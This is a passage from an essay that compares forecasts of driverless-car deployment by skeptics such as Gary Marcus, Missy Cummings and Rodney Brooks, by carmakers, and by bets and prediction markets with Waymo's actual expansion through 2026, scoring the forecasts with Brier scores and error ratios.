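Marcus did worse on Waymo. In late October 2023, as Cruise was collapsing, he passed on a rumor in *I lost my license* that Waymo needed a lot of customization for each small stretch of road, perhaps including hand-written rules. If so, he wrote, what worked in San Francisco might not work elsewhere, and every new territory could require a lot of expensive work. Waymo has since reached 14 cities, so its method does carry over. The work may still be expensive, but Waymo doesn't publish what it costs to open a city. New York, his example from 2016, is not among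 the 14, so that example remains unresolved.

Marcus's boldest forecast was that driverless cars would be an "epic fail". It looked plausible in late 2023, when most of the companies had closed or were struggling. But even the Dallas Express' *Waymo's Robotaxi Problem Is Getting Harder To Ignore* (2026), a column that mocks Waymo's mishaps, reports that the company provides roughly 500,000 paid rides a week. The forecast is wrong about the technology in 2026, though it could still come true financially, because Waymo has spent far more than it earns.

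Marcus became more careful as Waymo grew. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he predicted with high confidence that driverless cars would operate in only a modest number of cities, "mainly in the West", and credited Brooks with the same view. The main part held, since robotaxis ran in around 20 cities worldwide that year, nearly all with mild winters or restrictions in bad weather. "Mainly in the West" is harder to judge. It fits Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles if he meant the American West, but it is doubtful if he meant Western countries, because Chinese companies probably ran more than half of the world's robotaxis. The prediction was also fairly safe, because Waymo served three cities when he made it and only an extraordinary year would have proved him wrong.

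A year later Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, most of them about other kinds of AI. His list for 2026 includes no prediction about driverless cars, but he has a bet with Nathan Young on Waymo and Tesla robotaxis, for which Metaculus (2025) opened a forecasting question.

Marcus's prediction for 2029, as Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* lists it, defines a major city as one with at least 100,000 people. The world has thousands of those, so the upper limit is almost impossible to exceed. The first half of the prediction, that driverless taxi rides will be common by 2029, is more interesting because in 2023 he expected the industry to look like an epic failure within a few years.

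### Cummings, Piekniewski and Wozniak

Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who was then a professor at Duke University, studies how people and automated systems work together. She gave her clearest forecast in McKinsey Global Institute's *From fighter pilot to robotics pioneer*, an interview that Conversable Economist (2021) dates to September 22, 2021. She said robotaxis safe enough for commercial use would not come "anytime soon" because the cars could not reason under uncertainty, whether it came from the weather, other people or a fault in the car. She allowed for slow shuttles and perhaps "some very limited geo-fenced operations for robo-taxis", meaning taxis confined to a mapped area.

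When she spoke, Waymo's limited service near Phoenix had already been open to the public for almost a year. Less than three years later, anyone could ride in San Francisco. "Anytime soon" is too vague for this to prove her wrong, but "very limited" was too pessimistic for a service that now covers about 350 square miles of Phoenix alone. The shuttles she thought more likely have achieved much less. She was right that Waymo and Cruise would fall short of the reach they expected at the time, and Cruise fell further short than she predicted.

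Cummings also implied a deadline. She said that she never wanted her 14-year-old daughter to drive, but that as a researcher she recognized driverless cars would not arrive in time to prevent it. Her daughter would have reached 16, the usual age for a license in the United States, in about 2023. Families could not buy a car that drove itself then, and they still cannot. Her forecast was more accurate than Chris Urmson's, who had made the opposite prediction about his son.

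Filip Piekniewski, a computer-vision researcher, was gloomier than Marcus and even less specific. In 2017 he wrote in *Autonomous car safety myths and facts* that driverless cars were possible in principle but that the technology was not mature enough. In *AI winter is well on its way*, Piekniewski (2018) wrote that the hype was faltering most visibly in autonomous driving. He declined to say when an AI winter (a period when money and interest drain out of the field) would come, comparing it to a stock market crash, which nobody can time precisely (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018).

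Piekniewski (2018) made one claim specific enough to check. In *AI winter - update*, published in October 2018, he granted that Waymo was probably the most advanced company but denied that it was "anywhere near to actually deploying anything seriously". He relied on press reports that its test cars in the Phoenix area had trouble with left turns and merging onto freeways. Waymo opened to the public there two years later, and to everyone in San Francisco almost six years after he wrote. Whether he was right depends on how many years "anywhere near" covers and whether a suburban service counts as a serious deployment. He also said that a profitable service was even further away, which Waymo has not yet disproved.

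Piekniewski (2021), in *Ai mid 2021. Self driving car meets reality*, correctly judged that Elon Musk had failed to keep his promise that Teslas would reach Level 5 by the end of 2020. But according to Marcus, Piekniewski was about ready in October 2023 to declare the whole driverless effort over, including Waymo's. Eight months later, Waymo dropped its waiting list in San Francisco.

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had believed in driverless cars, but he told a car industry conference in October 2019 that he had given up on Level 5. Reports differ on how certain he was. Finlay (2019), in *Apple's 'Woz' Sees Autonomous Vehicles as Long Way Off*, quotes him as not seeing it "in my lifetime", while Morris (2019), in *Apple Co-Founder Steve Wozniak Pumps the Brakes on Autonomous Vehicles*, has him saying he didn't know if it would happen in that time. Wozniak was 69, so even the firmer version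 rules out Level 5 for only a few decades at most. It has held for seven years. Waymo's growth doesn't contradict it, because Waymo's cars are Level 4. According to Highways Magazine, Wozniak made an exception for well-mapped stretches of road without debris, roadwork or anything unusual.

### How Waymo runs a service without solving the problem

Waymo's cars still handle some situations badly. In 2026 the company recalled about 4,000 of them over their behavior in construction zones. Sullivan (2026), in *As AI enters the real world, it's going to crash into the Plateau Effect*, reports that cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works six times in April, and that cars in San Francisco drove between the cones marking a closed lane seven times in May. Five years earlier, Cummings had told Fortune (2021) about a driverless car that got stuck because it couldn't find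 a way around an orange cone.

Waymo's managers partly agree with Marcus. Srikanth Thirumalai, who is in charge of the cars' onboard software, told Axios that better AI is not enough to put driverless cars on the road safely at scale. Unlike Marcus, the company thinks other engineering can make up for what the AI lacks.

Some of that engineering reduces surprises. A car that stays inside a mapped area has the lanes, signals and turn restrictions stored in advance, so it needs to interpret only what has changed. Wozniak's exception was similar, but he assumed that someone would also have to keep the road clear. Waymo drives on ordinary streets with rubbish and roadwork, so he underestimated how much a good map would help.

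Extra sensors also help. Thirumalai told Fortune (2025) that lidar and radar provide "an additional safety net" beyond cameras. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, so a car can detect and avoid a large solid object, such as a parked jet, even if its software can't identify it. But lidar can't determine whether concrete is still wet or whether a sign closing a ramp applies today.

In the remaining cases, the car can stop and get help from remote staff, who in Marcus's terms supply the missing common sense. Often the car doesn't need their help. In Marcus's parade example, for instance, the sensible response is to stop and wait, which a car can do even if it can't recognize a parade.

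Stopping mostly causes delay, as it did when cars blocked intersections during San Francisco's power cut. Failures are more dangerous when the car doesn't detect that anything is wrong, as when Waymo's cars drove into the construction zones instead of stopping to request help. Marcus's argument is strongest here, because a system that can misread an unfamiliar scene can also misjudge how familiar the scene is, and then neither caution nor remote staff will help. Against this, Sullivan points out that construction is not rare on highways. A shortage of examples therefore can't fully explain the failures there, and more examples might well fix them.

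These failures were also infrequent. At its February rate of 4 million miles a week, Waymo would have driven about 35 million miles in April and May, with 13 reported events. Only a small part of that driving was on freeways, so the rate per freeway mile was higher. But the critics had expected much more to go wrong once hundreds of thousands of members of the public were riding every week.

### The critics' reply

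Marcus and Cummings argue that a car with remote helpers isn't driving itself. In *Missy Cummings*, an interview transcript from the Center for Auto Safety, Cummings calls such cars as far from truly autonomous "as you could imagine" because, she says, teams of people elsewhere interpret signs for them. In November 2023, after Cruise disclosed how much remote help its cars got, Marcus proposed a separate category of "remotely-assisted driving", which he considered basically the same as driver assistance with the assistant outside the car.

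They are right that the need for helpers shows that edge cases remain unsolved, but the comparison with driver assistance goes too far. A person supervising a Tesla has to watch the road constantly, because the car may not detect its own mistake. Waymo's staff wait for a request, and each covers about 23 moving cars by the rough estimate given earlier, which is too many for one person to watch constantly.

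Marcus, unlike Brooks, gave some idea of how much help is too much. He wrote that true self-driving was a long way off if the cars were leaning on call centers "heavily (eg hourly)". At 15 miles per hour, Waymo's official stops in California come about 14 hours apart. If quick requests are included, the earlier guess was one every 80 minutes, which would be close to Marcus's example of heavy use.

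Even if the reply is entirely right, it makes few of the failed predictions correct. Marcus doubted that Waymo's methods would work in new places, and Cummings expected very limited operations. Both predictions were about where the cars could run a service, and acknowledging that the cars get help doesn't reduce the number of cities they serve. The claims about Level 5 and about owners' cars have held so far under any definition, so they don't depend on the reply.

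It does support Marcus's statement in August 2023 that no truly self-driving cars existed yet. But he didn't keep to that standard. His entry for 2025 defined "truly driverless cars" as cars in which no human has to attend to traffic. He wrote that they would "continue" to operate in a modest number of cities, although none existed under the stricter definition.

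## Bets, forecasting platforms and expert surveys

Marcus could define a driverless car one way in 2023 and another in 2025 because nobody would lose anything by it. In a bet, the two sides have to agree on a date and terms before either knows the result, and the loser pays. Marcus (2022) had himself argued for public bets after he and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa challenged Elon Musk to one about AI and got no reply. He thought bets would make people who hype the technology "stand by their claims".

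A bet also tells us something about probability, which most of the skeptics' essays left out. Suppose two people stake $100 each at even odds. Someone who thinks the event has probability *p* and bets that it will happen expects to gain

$100*p* − $100(1 − *p*) = $200*p* − $100

This is positive only if *p* is above 0.5, so a person who takes the skeptical side presumably puts the chance below 50%. The bet doesn't show how far below, because someone who puts it at 45% and someone who puts it at 5% take the same side and collect the same $100 if they win.

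### Ten cities by July 2023

In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that driverless ride-sharing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Nearly everyone he talked to disagreed, so he made about a dozen similar bets. That April he put the chance at 60%, so he expected to gain only $20 for every $100 staked. He bet more to put his view on record than to make money. By 2018 his estimate had fallen below 50%.

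He lost all of them. At the deadline, Phoenix was the only city he thought might clearly qualify. Others pointed out that Cruise was carrying passengers too, but its San Francisco service had a waiting list, and many customers could ride only between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. in half of the city. Even a generous list of the places where Cruise had opened, had announced service or seemed to be preparing it came to eight.

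Christiano had talked to people in technology companies and universities, and almost all of them thought 50% was too high. The three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. Three engineers are a tiny sample, but they held this view in the same years that Ford and General Motors were announcing launch dates.

Looking back, Christiano thought he should have said 30% to 40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. A 10% forecast would have scored much better, with a Brier score of 0.01 against 0.12 for 35% and 0.36 for 60% (lower is better). But a single result always gives the best score to the most extreme forecast in the right direction, so it can't show that 10% was the sensible estimate in 2016. Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas 31 months after his deadline, despite a pandemic that had badly hurt ride-hailing, and a miss of that size doesn't make the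 original bet look absurd.

After losing, he gave a new median estimate of 2.5 years, or about the end of January 2026, for when a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. He had first written two years but changed it within a minute, and he told readers to take that as a sign of how stable the number was.

He was either a month late or most of a year late, depending on two details he left open. One is whether a city counts while Waymo is still choosing riders from a waiting list. The other is how to count cities. Waymo's ten areas in February 2026 included Orlando, which is among the 50 largest metropolitan areas but not the 50 largest cities. The Bay Area service covers two of the 50 largest cities, San Francisco and San Jose.

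| Who can ride | San Jose | Tenth city reached | Delay after the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited riders | Counted separately | February 24, 2026 | Under a month |
| Invited riders | Not counted | April 2026, with Nashville | Two to three months |
| Everyone | Counted separately | August 20, 2026, with Houston | Almost seven months |
| Everyone | Not counted | October 14, 2026, with San Antonio and San Diego | Eight and a half months |

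The last date comes from Waymo's *From the road* (2026), a series of short posts on its blog. All four counts include Austin and Atlanta, where Waymo partners with Uber, according to Dallas Innovates.

The revised forecast was good by any of these counts. His 2016 estimate had put the halfway point a little before July 2023, nearly three years too early. In 2023 he also said he would take the original bet again, at even odds, with a deadline of July 2028. By the strictest count, he would have won that bet 21 months before the deadline.

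In mid-2026 Christiano reviewed the forecast and expected the condition to be met by late July, slightly before three years were up. He seems to have treated a waiting list as disqualifying, in which case this was also a little too early. He had also assumed that all 11 of Waymo's cities were among the 50 largest. It was an easy mistake to make. In a July 8 post, Waymo described a network of "over 10 cities" where anyone could download the app and hail a car, but it didn't drop its waiting lists in Dallas and Houston until August, or in San Antonio until October. The post's claim is true only if places like San Jose and the suburbs of Phoenix count as cities, and a judge who relied on it to settle a bet would have paid out too soon.

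Some of the original bets set a harder condition, requiring the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes after allowing for bad weather. Christiano's median for that version was 3.5 years, or about the end of January 2027, which will probably turn out to be too early. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo serves 50 square miles in each of Dallas and Houston, which leaves out most of both cities, and Waymo would have to expand very quickly to change that in two months.

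### Las Vegas by May 2024

Long Bets is a public registry of wagers that the Long Now Foundation opened in 2002. Two people put up equal stakes of at least $200 on a prediction about something at least two years away, and the money goes to the winner's chosen charity. One bet registered in 2016 was that driverless cars would be commercially available in Las Vegas by May 27, 2024.

The rules make a long bet expensive. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, an analysis from 2017, assumed that the registry's fund would earn 3% a year, against 7% in the stock market. Someone who wants to give money to charity in *t* years then does better by betting than by investing only if the chance of winning, *p*, satisfies

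2*p* × 1.03^*t* > 1.07^*t*

A person who cared only about the money would need to be at least 68% sure of winning to take either side of an eight-year bet like the one on Las Vegas. Many bettors probably care more about the publicity.

The same analysis found more than three times as many false predictions as true ones among expired Long Bets predictions on all subjects, so a skeptic could have made money by betting against all of them.

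The forecaster who wrote the analysis in 2017 had more than 2,000 judged predictions, yet gave only a 20% chance to the registry's skeptical entry that no fully autonomous car would be "marketed to the general public by 2025". That estimate was much closer to the companies' view than to Brooks's. No carmaker sold such a car, so the entry was right and the estimate gets a Brier score of 0.64.

The skeptic also won the Las Vegas bet. Barnett (2020) had put the same question to Metaculus users in *Longbets series*, and 126 people made forecasts. Their final estimate was 1%, and the question resolved No. That estimate shows little forecasting skill, since by the last weeks it was clear that no such service was about to open. Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas on September 10, 2025, fifteen and a half months after the deadline.

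For a forecast made eight years ahead, that is a near miss. People could also dispute what Zoox's opening would have proved. Its rides were free at first, which makes "commercially available" doubtful. The bet's terms ruled out requiring a passenger to take over the driving, but they didn't mention employees. That rule alone would allow a car with a safety driver at the wheel, and only the word "driverless" excludes it.

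Three days after the deadline, a Metaculus user posted the question again with a new date, May 28, 2029. The site's forecasters had rightly given up on 2024, but they thought the cars would probably arrive by the new date. According to Metaculus' *Long bet rerun* (2024), 26 forecasters put the chance at 80% in January 2025, and the forecast had risen to 85% by June, before Zoox opened.

### Level 5 by 2030

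John Carmack, a programmer of the video game Doom, has bet $10,000 that Level 5 cars will be commercially available to passengers in major cities by January 1, 2030. His opponent is Jeff Atwood, co-founder of the programming site Stack Overflow. In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Atwood (2022) wrote that he was betting against because he thought everyone was underestimating how difficult full autonomy is, but that he would be delighted to lose. The money goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

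They wrote better terms than most bettors. A major city is any of the ten most populous in the United States. The car has to do all the driving in all conditions except natural disasters or emergencies, and the passenger only gets in and picks a destination.

The outcome of Carmack's bet depends on the level of automation it requires. Waymo already carries passengers in at least six of the ten biggest cities (Los Angeles, Houston, Phoenix, San Antonio, San Diego and Dallas), so he would have won a bet on Level 4 with more than three years left, but nobody has a Level 5 car to offer.

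The terms could still be disputed. A Level 5 car has no geographic limits, but the bet only requires the car to be available in a big city. Suppose that by 2029 a company's taxis drive on every street in Chicago, even in blizzards, but never leave the metropolitan area. Carmack could say that they meet the terms, while Atwood could answer that a car confined to Chicago is Level 4 by definition. I think Atwood would be right, because the two men named the SAE standard in the bet. The terms also require "zero human attention or interaction" during the journey. That phrase follows a description of the passenger, so it probably doesn't rule out remote staff, but Atwood doesn't mention them.

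Some forecasters have thought Carmack's chances were decent. In June 2025, traders on the play-money prediction market Manifold put the chance of Level 5 cars by the end of 2029 at 48%, in a market titled *Will Level 5 self driving cars be available by (YEAR)?* Its terms are stricter than Carmack's in some ways, because consumers in both the US and Europe must be able to get the car for not much more than the price of an expensive ordinary car. The 48% looks too high to me, since eighteen months later the companies with the best driving software were putting their effort into expanding to more cities.

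Metaculus users were optimistic too. Another question there, also based on a Long Bets entry, is whether Tesla will be the first company to have a million Level 4 cars that can drive themselves on over 90% of public roads in the contiguous United States by the start of 2037. They put the chance at 60% in June 2025 and 66% that November, when Tesla's taxis still had safety monitors aboard.

### Marcus against Young

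Marcus has a bet with Nathan Young about the progress of Waymo's and Tesla's robotaxis. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Nathan Young* (2025) opened on June 25, 2025, three days after Tesla's launch in Austin. It closes on December 31, 2026, and is due to be resolved by March 1, 2027.

| | Marcus wins | Young wins | Other | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 65.6% | 26.5% | 8% | 8 |
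| November 2025 | 89.7% | 8.2% | 2.1% | 58 |

"Progress" in the question's title could mean several things. In absolute numbers, Waymo is far ahead. In the spring of 2026, Sherwood News counted 11 markets for Waymo and listed the Bay Area and Austin as Tesla's main ones. Tesla would compare better on growth rate because it started with almost nothing. For example, a company that goes from 20 cars to 400 has grown twentyfold. A bet could also be about whether Tesla passes some fixed threshold, regardless of Waymo's size or either company's growth rate.

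A year before the bet closed, forecasters who had looked at it strongly favored Marcus. The odds don't show that he needs Waymo's lead to win. If he wins, the result would support his judgment of Tesla, where his record was already good, but not his doubts about Waymo.

### The Wharton forecasting challenge

A bet shows what only two people thought. The best source for a crowd's view at the height of the industry's promises is a forecasting tournament that the Wharton School ran with Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde report in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* that nearly 1,600 people made almost 12,000 forecasts between July 2017 and August 2018. Eight of the 17 questions were about autonomous vehicles. The table leaves out three of these: one about a lawsuit, one about copies of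 Baidu's driving software, and one about California's permits for driverless testing, which no company held by July 2018.

| Event | Forecasters | Crowd's estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo launches a driverless service open to the public before July 2018 | 370 | 75%, falling to 15% | Yes |
| General Motors tests an autonomous car in New York City before April 2018 | 409 | 70%, falling to 0% | No |
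| Audi sells or leases a car with its Level 3 traffic-jam system before July 20, 2018 | 312 | Never above 20% | No |
| The US president signs a law allowing more exemptions from vehicle safety standards before 2018 | 226 | About 30%, falling to 0% | No |
| Number of accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California, January to June 2018 | 496 | At first up to 90% for fewer than ten | 26 |

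Forecasters' early predictions were close to the companies' own. Their first consensus was optimistic on six of the eight questions, but it later turned pessimistic on five of those six. One question was whether General Motors would test in New York, as it had announced. A test with a backup driver would have counted. Forecasters gave this a 70% chance until the end of 2017, then changed their minds in January 2018. After an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, hardly anyone still expected the New York test to happen.

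The question about Waymo resolved Yes on March 13, 2018, more than two and a half years before the public could ride in Phoenix without a driver. This was possible because, under the question's background notes, a service offered only to volunteers in Waymo's Early Rider Program counted as open to the public. An employee could also ride along, but not in the driver's seat.

At 15%, the crowd's Brier score was 0.72, which is very poor. If the rule had required that any adult in Phoenix could order a ride, the answer would have been No and the same 15% would have scored 0.02. The crowd's pessimism was sound as a forecast of when ordinary people would get driverless taxis. People who had read the notes and knew about Waymo's trials could see that Yes was likely, and Kapoor and colleagues mention a minority who argued this.

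(Their text gives 520 forecasters for this question and their table gives 370. The larger number is also the table's figure for a question about a Tesla factory in China, so somebody probably copied the wrong row.)

The crowd favored the wrong outcome on only one other question in the tournament, and that one also involved careless reading. The question was about how many Model 3 cars Tesla would deliver, but people relied on a website that estimated how many the company was making.

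In June 2025, traders on Polymarket, where people bet real money, were betting on whether Tesla would launch a robotaxi service that month. Tesla did launch one, but those who had bet on it lost because the terms required a service open to the public, and Tesla was taking only invited riders, many of them well-known fans of the company. Fortune (2025) describes one account that had bought 420,000 shares at about 12 cents each, roughly $50,000 in all, and faced an 86% loss if it sold before the deadline.

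Tesla's launch would have passed under Wharton's rules. Its riders were a selected group, as Waymo's had been, and the safety monitor sat in the passenger seat. Waymo's service for its early riders would have failed under Polymarket's rules. The two services had much the same restrictions, yet the question about Waymo resolved Yes in 2018 and the one about Tesla resolved No in 2025. A tally of how often forecasters were "too optimistic about robotaxis" would therefore count the Tesla question as a case of excess optimism but not the Waymo question.

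Some people anticipated this kind of problem and stayed away. In the comments on a Manifold market, *Will at least 10 world cities have a generally available self-driving taxi*, one trader asked whether a service with a waiting list was "generally available". Another left because there were too many uncertainties about how the market would resolve.

### What automated-vehicle experts expected

Few people in these crowds built cars for a living. In about 2014, Steven Underwood of the University of Michigan–Dearborn surveyed engineers and researchers, mostly from the car industry. He used the Delphi method, in which experts usually answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. In *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems*, he summarizes when the respondents expected each kind of vehicle to reach the market.

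| System | Expected wait | Roughly | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated freeway driving, and shuttles in pedestrian zones | Within 5 years | By 2019 | Freeway driving only with a human on standby; shuttles mostly in trials with attendants |
| Highly automated self-driving vehicles in urban areas | About 10 years | 2024 | Yes, but only as taxis and within limited areas |
| Something like an automated taxi | At least 15 years | 2029 or later | Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2024 |

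The experts agreed fairly well about freeways and shuttles, where their forecasts were least accurate, and much less about city driving and taxis.

Like Shladover and Brooks, the surveyed experts expected automation to begin on the easiest roads and to reach taxis last. Their agreement with Shladover is not entirely independent, because he helped write the questionnaire. The panel had to predict when a shuttle, a freeway system, a city car and a taxi would arrive, and experts given those four will tend to put them in that order.

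Underwood describes a driverless taxi as one that can travel "to most places" with no human aboard, so whether the taxi forecast was accurate also depends on which places count. If the phrase means most places in the country, no such taxi existed by late 2026 and the forecast may yet prove right. The experts were at least five years too pessimistic if it means most places a passenger in San Francisco wants to go.

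On taxis, these experts' forecasts were much closer to the skeptics' than to the companies'. Their earliest date, 2029, is three years before Brooks's 2032 and eight years after Ford's 2021. The engineers Christiano talked to in 2016 also leaned toward the skeptics, which is consistent with his later view that the cars had spread faster than most technical people expected in 2016. On freeway driving, the panel agreed with the companies, and both were wrong. Many of these experts worked in the industry whose executives soon promised robotaxis by 2019 or 2021, so those promises were a poor guide to what the industry's own engineers believed.

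## Were the skeptics better calibrated than the industry?

The public mostly heard from the industry's executives, whatever its engineers believed. Rodney Brooks keeps a table of twenty predictions from around 2017, most of them by executives, and reprints it in his yearly scorecards. In January 2026 he wrote that eighteen of the twenty should have come true by then and that none had, even late. If he is right, almost any skeptic did better than the industry. But the table needs checking, because Brooks judges these predictions by a definition that also favors one of his own.

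### The executives' promises

Brooks took the predictions from Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts*, a web page that collected them from 2012 on. The predictions were chosen before anyone knew the results, which makes the list better evidence than a later collection of famous failures. But his totals don't add up. In January 2022 Brooks counted 23 predictions, 17 of them due by the end of 2021. He later marked one more for 2024 and three for 2025, which makes at least 21 due, not 18. The web page has 26 forecasts, 23 of them due by the end of 2025. The table below shows about half of those, judged by their plain wording, with remote help allowed.

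| Who | Year | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | Google's driverless cars on the market by 2018 | About two years late, if taxi rides count |
| Andy Palmer, Nissan | 2013 | Fully autonomous Nissans for consumers by 2020 | Wrong |
| Dieter Zetsche, Daimler | 2014 | Cars that need no human could be on the market by 2025 | Arguable |
| Wolfgang Epple, Jaguar Land Rover | 2014 | Its own fully autonomous cars within ten years | Wrong |
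| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2015 | Fully autonomous Teslas ready by 2018, with approval one to three years later | Wrong |
| Anthony Foxx, US transportation secretary | 2015 | Driverless cars in use all over the world within ten years | Arguable |
| Toyota | 2015 | First models that drive themselves on highways by 2020 | Not a promise of driverless cars |
| Richard Holman, General Motors | 2016 | Most of the industry expects self-driving cars on the road by 2020 | Right, near Phoenix |
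| Harald Krüger, BMW | 2016 | A self-driving electric BMW in 2021 | Wrong |
| nuTonomy, a robotaxi start-up | 2016 | Taxis in Singapore by 2018 and in ten cities worldwide by 2020 | Wrong |
| Mark Fields, Ford | 2016 | Cars without pedals or steering wheels for taxi fleets by 2021 | Wrong |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 2017 | Fully autonomous cars on the road within four years | Right, near Phoenix |

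A prediction by Huang, Nvidia's CEO, is the best evidence against Brooks's "none". In October 2017 he said it would take "no more than four years to have fully autonomous cars on the road", according to The Star's *Chipmaker Nvidia's CEO sees fully autonomous cars within four years* (2017). He declined to say when most cars would be autonomous. Waymo opened its driverless service near Phoenix a year before his deadline.

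Huang's prediction came true, but probably not in the way he meant, and a fair reader could still mark him wrong because of what he said next. VentureBeat (2017) reported that in November he expected robot taxis to multiply first and the first Level 4 cars to follow in late 2020 or 2021. Since he listed the taxis separately, he probably meant cars that people could buy. Two months later he told Lashinsky (2018) that cars on fixed routes in limited areas would come first and that "true" self-driving cars were further off.

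Brooks defends his 2032 taxi prediction by appealing to what people meant by "driverless" in 2018. By that test he has a defense and Huang was wrong, but if the predictions are judged by their plain wording, Huang was right and Brooks was wrong. It is only fair to apply the same test to the executives and the skeptic.

Ford's promise failed on any reading, but sources differ on how firm it was. The company's August 2016 press release, which Electrek reprinted, announced a target and an "intent". The following January, Fields said he hoped to have the car by 2021, according to Axios' *The race to the finish for self-driving cars*. The *Looking Further* page on Ford's website stated flatly that "we will have" it. Autovista24's *BMW sees chance for full autonomy by 2021* overstated the promise, listing Ford among the companies aiming for Level 5 when the press release had said Level 4. Quartz's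 *A timeline of when self-driving cars will be on the road* was more accurate, explaining that the car would drive itself only in parts of major cities that Ford had mapped in detail.

The certainty of BMW's date also varied between reports, from a promise in MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* to a chance in Autovista24's headline. Toyota's entry hardly belongs in the table, because the company used "autonomous" to mean cars that could get on and off the highway and change lanes by themselves, according to Nextgov's *A Timeline of When Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road* (2017).

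Some of the other entries aren't promises either. Holman was describing what his industry thought. Volkswagen's head of digital strategy expected self-driving cars on the market by 2019 but didn't claim they would be Volkswagens. In 2015 Fields gave a date of 2020 for the whole industry but avoided committing Ford to anything.

Zetsche's and Foxx's predictions came close. Zetsche thought that driverless cars might not have a steering wheel, and in September 2025 Zoox began carrying the public around Las Vegas in vehicles without one. But he said they would be "on the market", and Zoox's vehicles are not for sale. Foxx predicted driverless cars "all over the world", but robotaxis ran in only around 20 cities in 2025, mostly in the United States and China.

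Judged by their plain wording, Huang's and Holman's predictions came true. A lenient judge might add four more, from Zetsche, Foxx, and executives at Ford and Intel who said only that such cars would reach the market or be available, for a total of between two and six of the 23. Brooks counts none only because he doesn't consider a car with remote help driverless. He is right about the largest group, since every carmaker that gave a date for selling its own driverless car missed it.

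Brooks is less reliable about Musk. In January 2025 he wrote that Musk had promised the same milestone for "next year" eleven years in a row. But the page Brooks used for his table has longer forecasts from the first two of those years. In October 2014 Musk expected to be able to sleep in the car in five or six years, and thought regulators would take another two or three to approve it. In September 2015 he said 2018.

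### Two events that both sides dated

Skeptics and executives can be compared directly only if they predicted the same thing. They came close to doing so for two events. The first is a robotaxi service in a major US city that anyone can use, with riders choosing their pick-up and drop-off points. The second is the same kind of service in ten US cities.

The first happened on June 25, 2024, when Waymo (2024) announced that anyone could hail a ride in San Francisco. The second happened on August 20, 2026, when Waymo dropped its waiting list in Houston. By then it was open to everyone in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and it had opened fully in four more cities that year: Miami and Orlando in April (Waymo, *Florida’s New Way to Ride*, 2026), Nashville by June 29 (Byrom, *Waymo Cars Back On The Road And Accepting Passengers*, 2026), and Dallas on August 4.

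In the next table, a positive error means the event came later than the forecaster predicted. The last column is the actual wait divided by the predicted wait, so a ratio above 1 means the forecaster was too optimistic and a ratio below 1 means the forecaster was too pessimistic.

| Forecast | Date of forecast | Predicted date | Actual date | Error in years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One city: Brooks | January 2018 | 2032 or later | June 2024 | −7.5 | 0.46 |
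| One city: Underwood's expert panel | About 2014 | 2029 or later | June 2024 | About −5 | About 0.7 |
| One city: Ford | August 2016 | End of 2021 | June 2024 | +2.5 | 1.46 |
| One city: Musk | April 2019 | End of 2020 | June 2024 | +3.5 | About 3.1 |
| One city: General Motors | November 2017 | End of 2019 | June 2024 | +4.5 | 3.15 |
| Ten cities: Brooks (fixed stops) | January 2018 | 2025 or later | August 2026 | +1.6 | 1.23 |
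| Ten cities: Christiano's first bet | April 2016 | July 2023 | August 2026 | +3.1 | 1.43 |
| Ten cities: Christiano's revised estimate | July 2023 | January 2026 | August 2026 | +0.6 | 1.22 |
| Ten cities: nuTonomy | August 2016 | End of 2020 | August 2026 | +5.6 | 2.30 |

Brooks's first row works like this. From January 1, 2018, he allowed at least 14 years, and San Francisco's service opened to everyone after about 6.5:

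6.5 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.46

A company that promised on the same day to offer the same service within two years would have a ratio of 6.5 ÷ 2, or about 3.2.

General Motors was more accurate than Brooks measured in years, but less accurate measured by ratio. General Motors missed by 4.5 years and Brooks by 7.5. But the wait Brooks predicted was too long by a factor of 2.2 (1 ÷ 0.46), while the wait General Motors predicted was too short by a factor of 3.15. The error in years is more useful to a city deciding whether to build a parking garage. The ratio is fairer to people who forecast far ahead, because everyone's errors in years are larger at that distance.

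Ford's date for the first city was the closest when measured in years, although its own car never arrived. The expert panel did about equally well by ratio, but it was too pessimistic. The midpoint between the General Motors and Brooks forecasts as of January 1, 2018, was the start of 2026, which was a year and a half too late but much closer than either forecast.

The apparent accuracy of Brooks's date for ten cities is misleading, because it was for taxis with fixed stops, in cars that people would also drive. He expected service without fixed stops in one city no earlier than 2032, so his date for such service in ten cities must also be 2032 or later. Using 2032 gives an error of −5.4 years and a ratio of 0.62. nuTonomy's figures make its forecast look slightly worse than it was, because it was planning for ten cities anywhere in the world. Musk's row makes his forecast look better than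 it was. He had promised a million robotaxis by the end of 2020, and Brooks and the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat every one that existed on the last day of that year.

Most skeptics are missing because they gave no usable date. Marcus and Cummings, for example, named no year for city taxis. Shladover's 2015 slides put an "automated taxi" well after 2040, which would give a ratio below 0.4, but he probably meant a taxi that could go anywhere.

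The choice of opening date matters too. Reuters' *Waymo's autonomous ride-hailing service now available to all in San Francisco* (2024) described the San Francisco opening as coming nearly four years after "a similar move in Phoenix". The Phoenix service covered suburbs, so it probably wasn't in a major city, though it could arguably count. August 2023 is another candidate because Waymo could by then charge for rides in San Francisco, but it was still admitting new riders gradually, and only a little over a thousand had been riding across the whole city (Waymo, 2023).

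| Opening | Brooks | Ford | General Motors |
|---|---|---|---|
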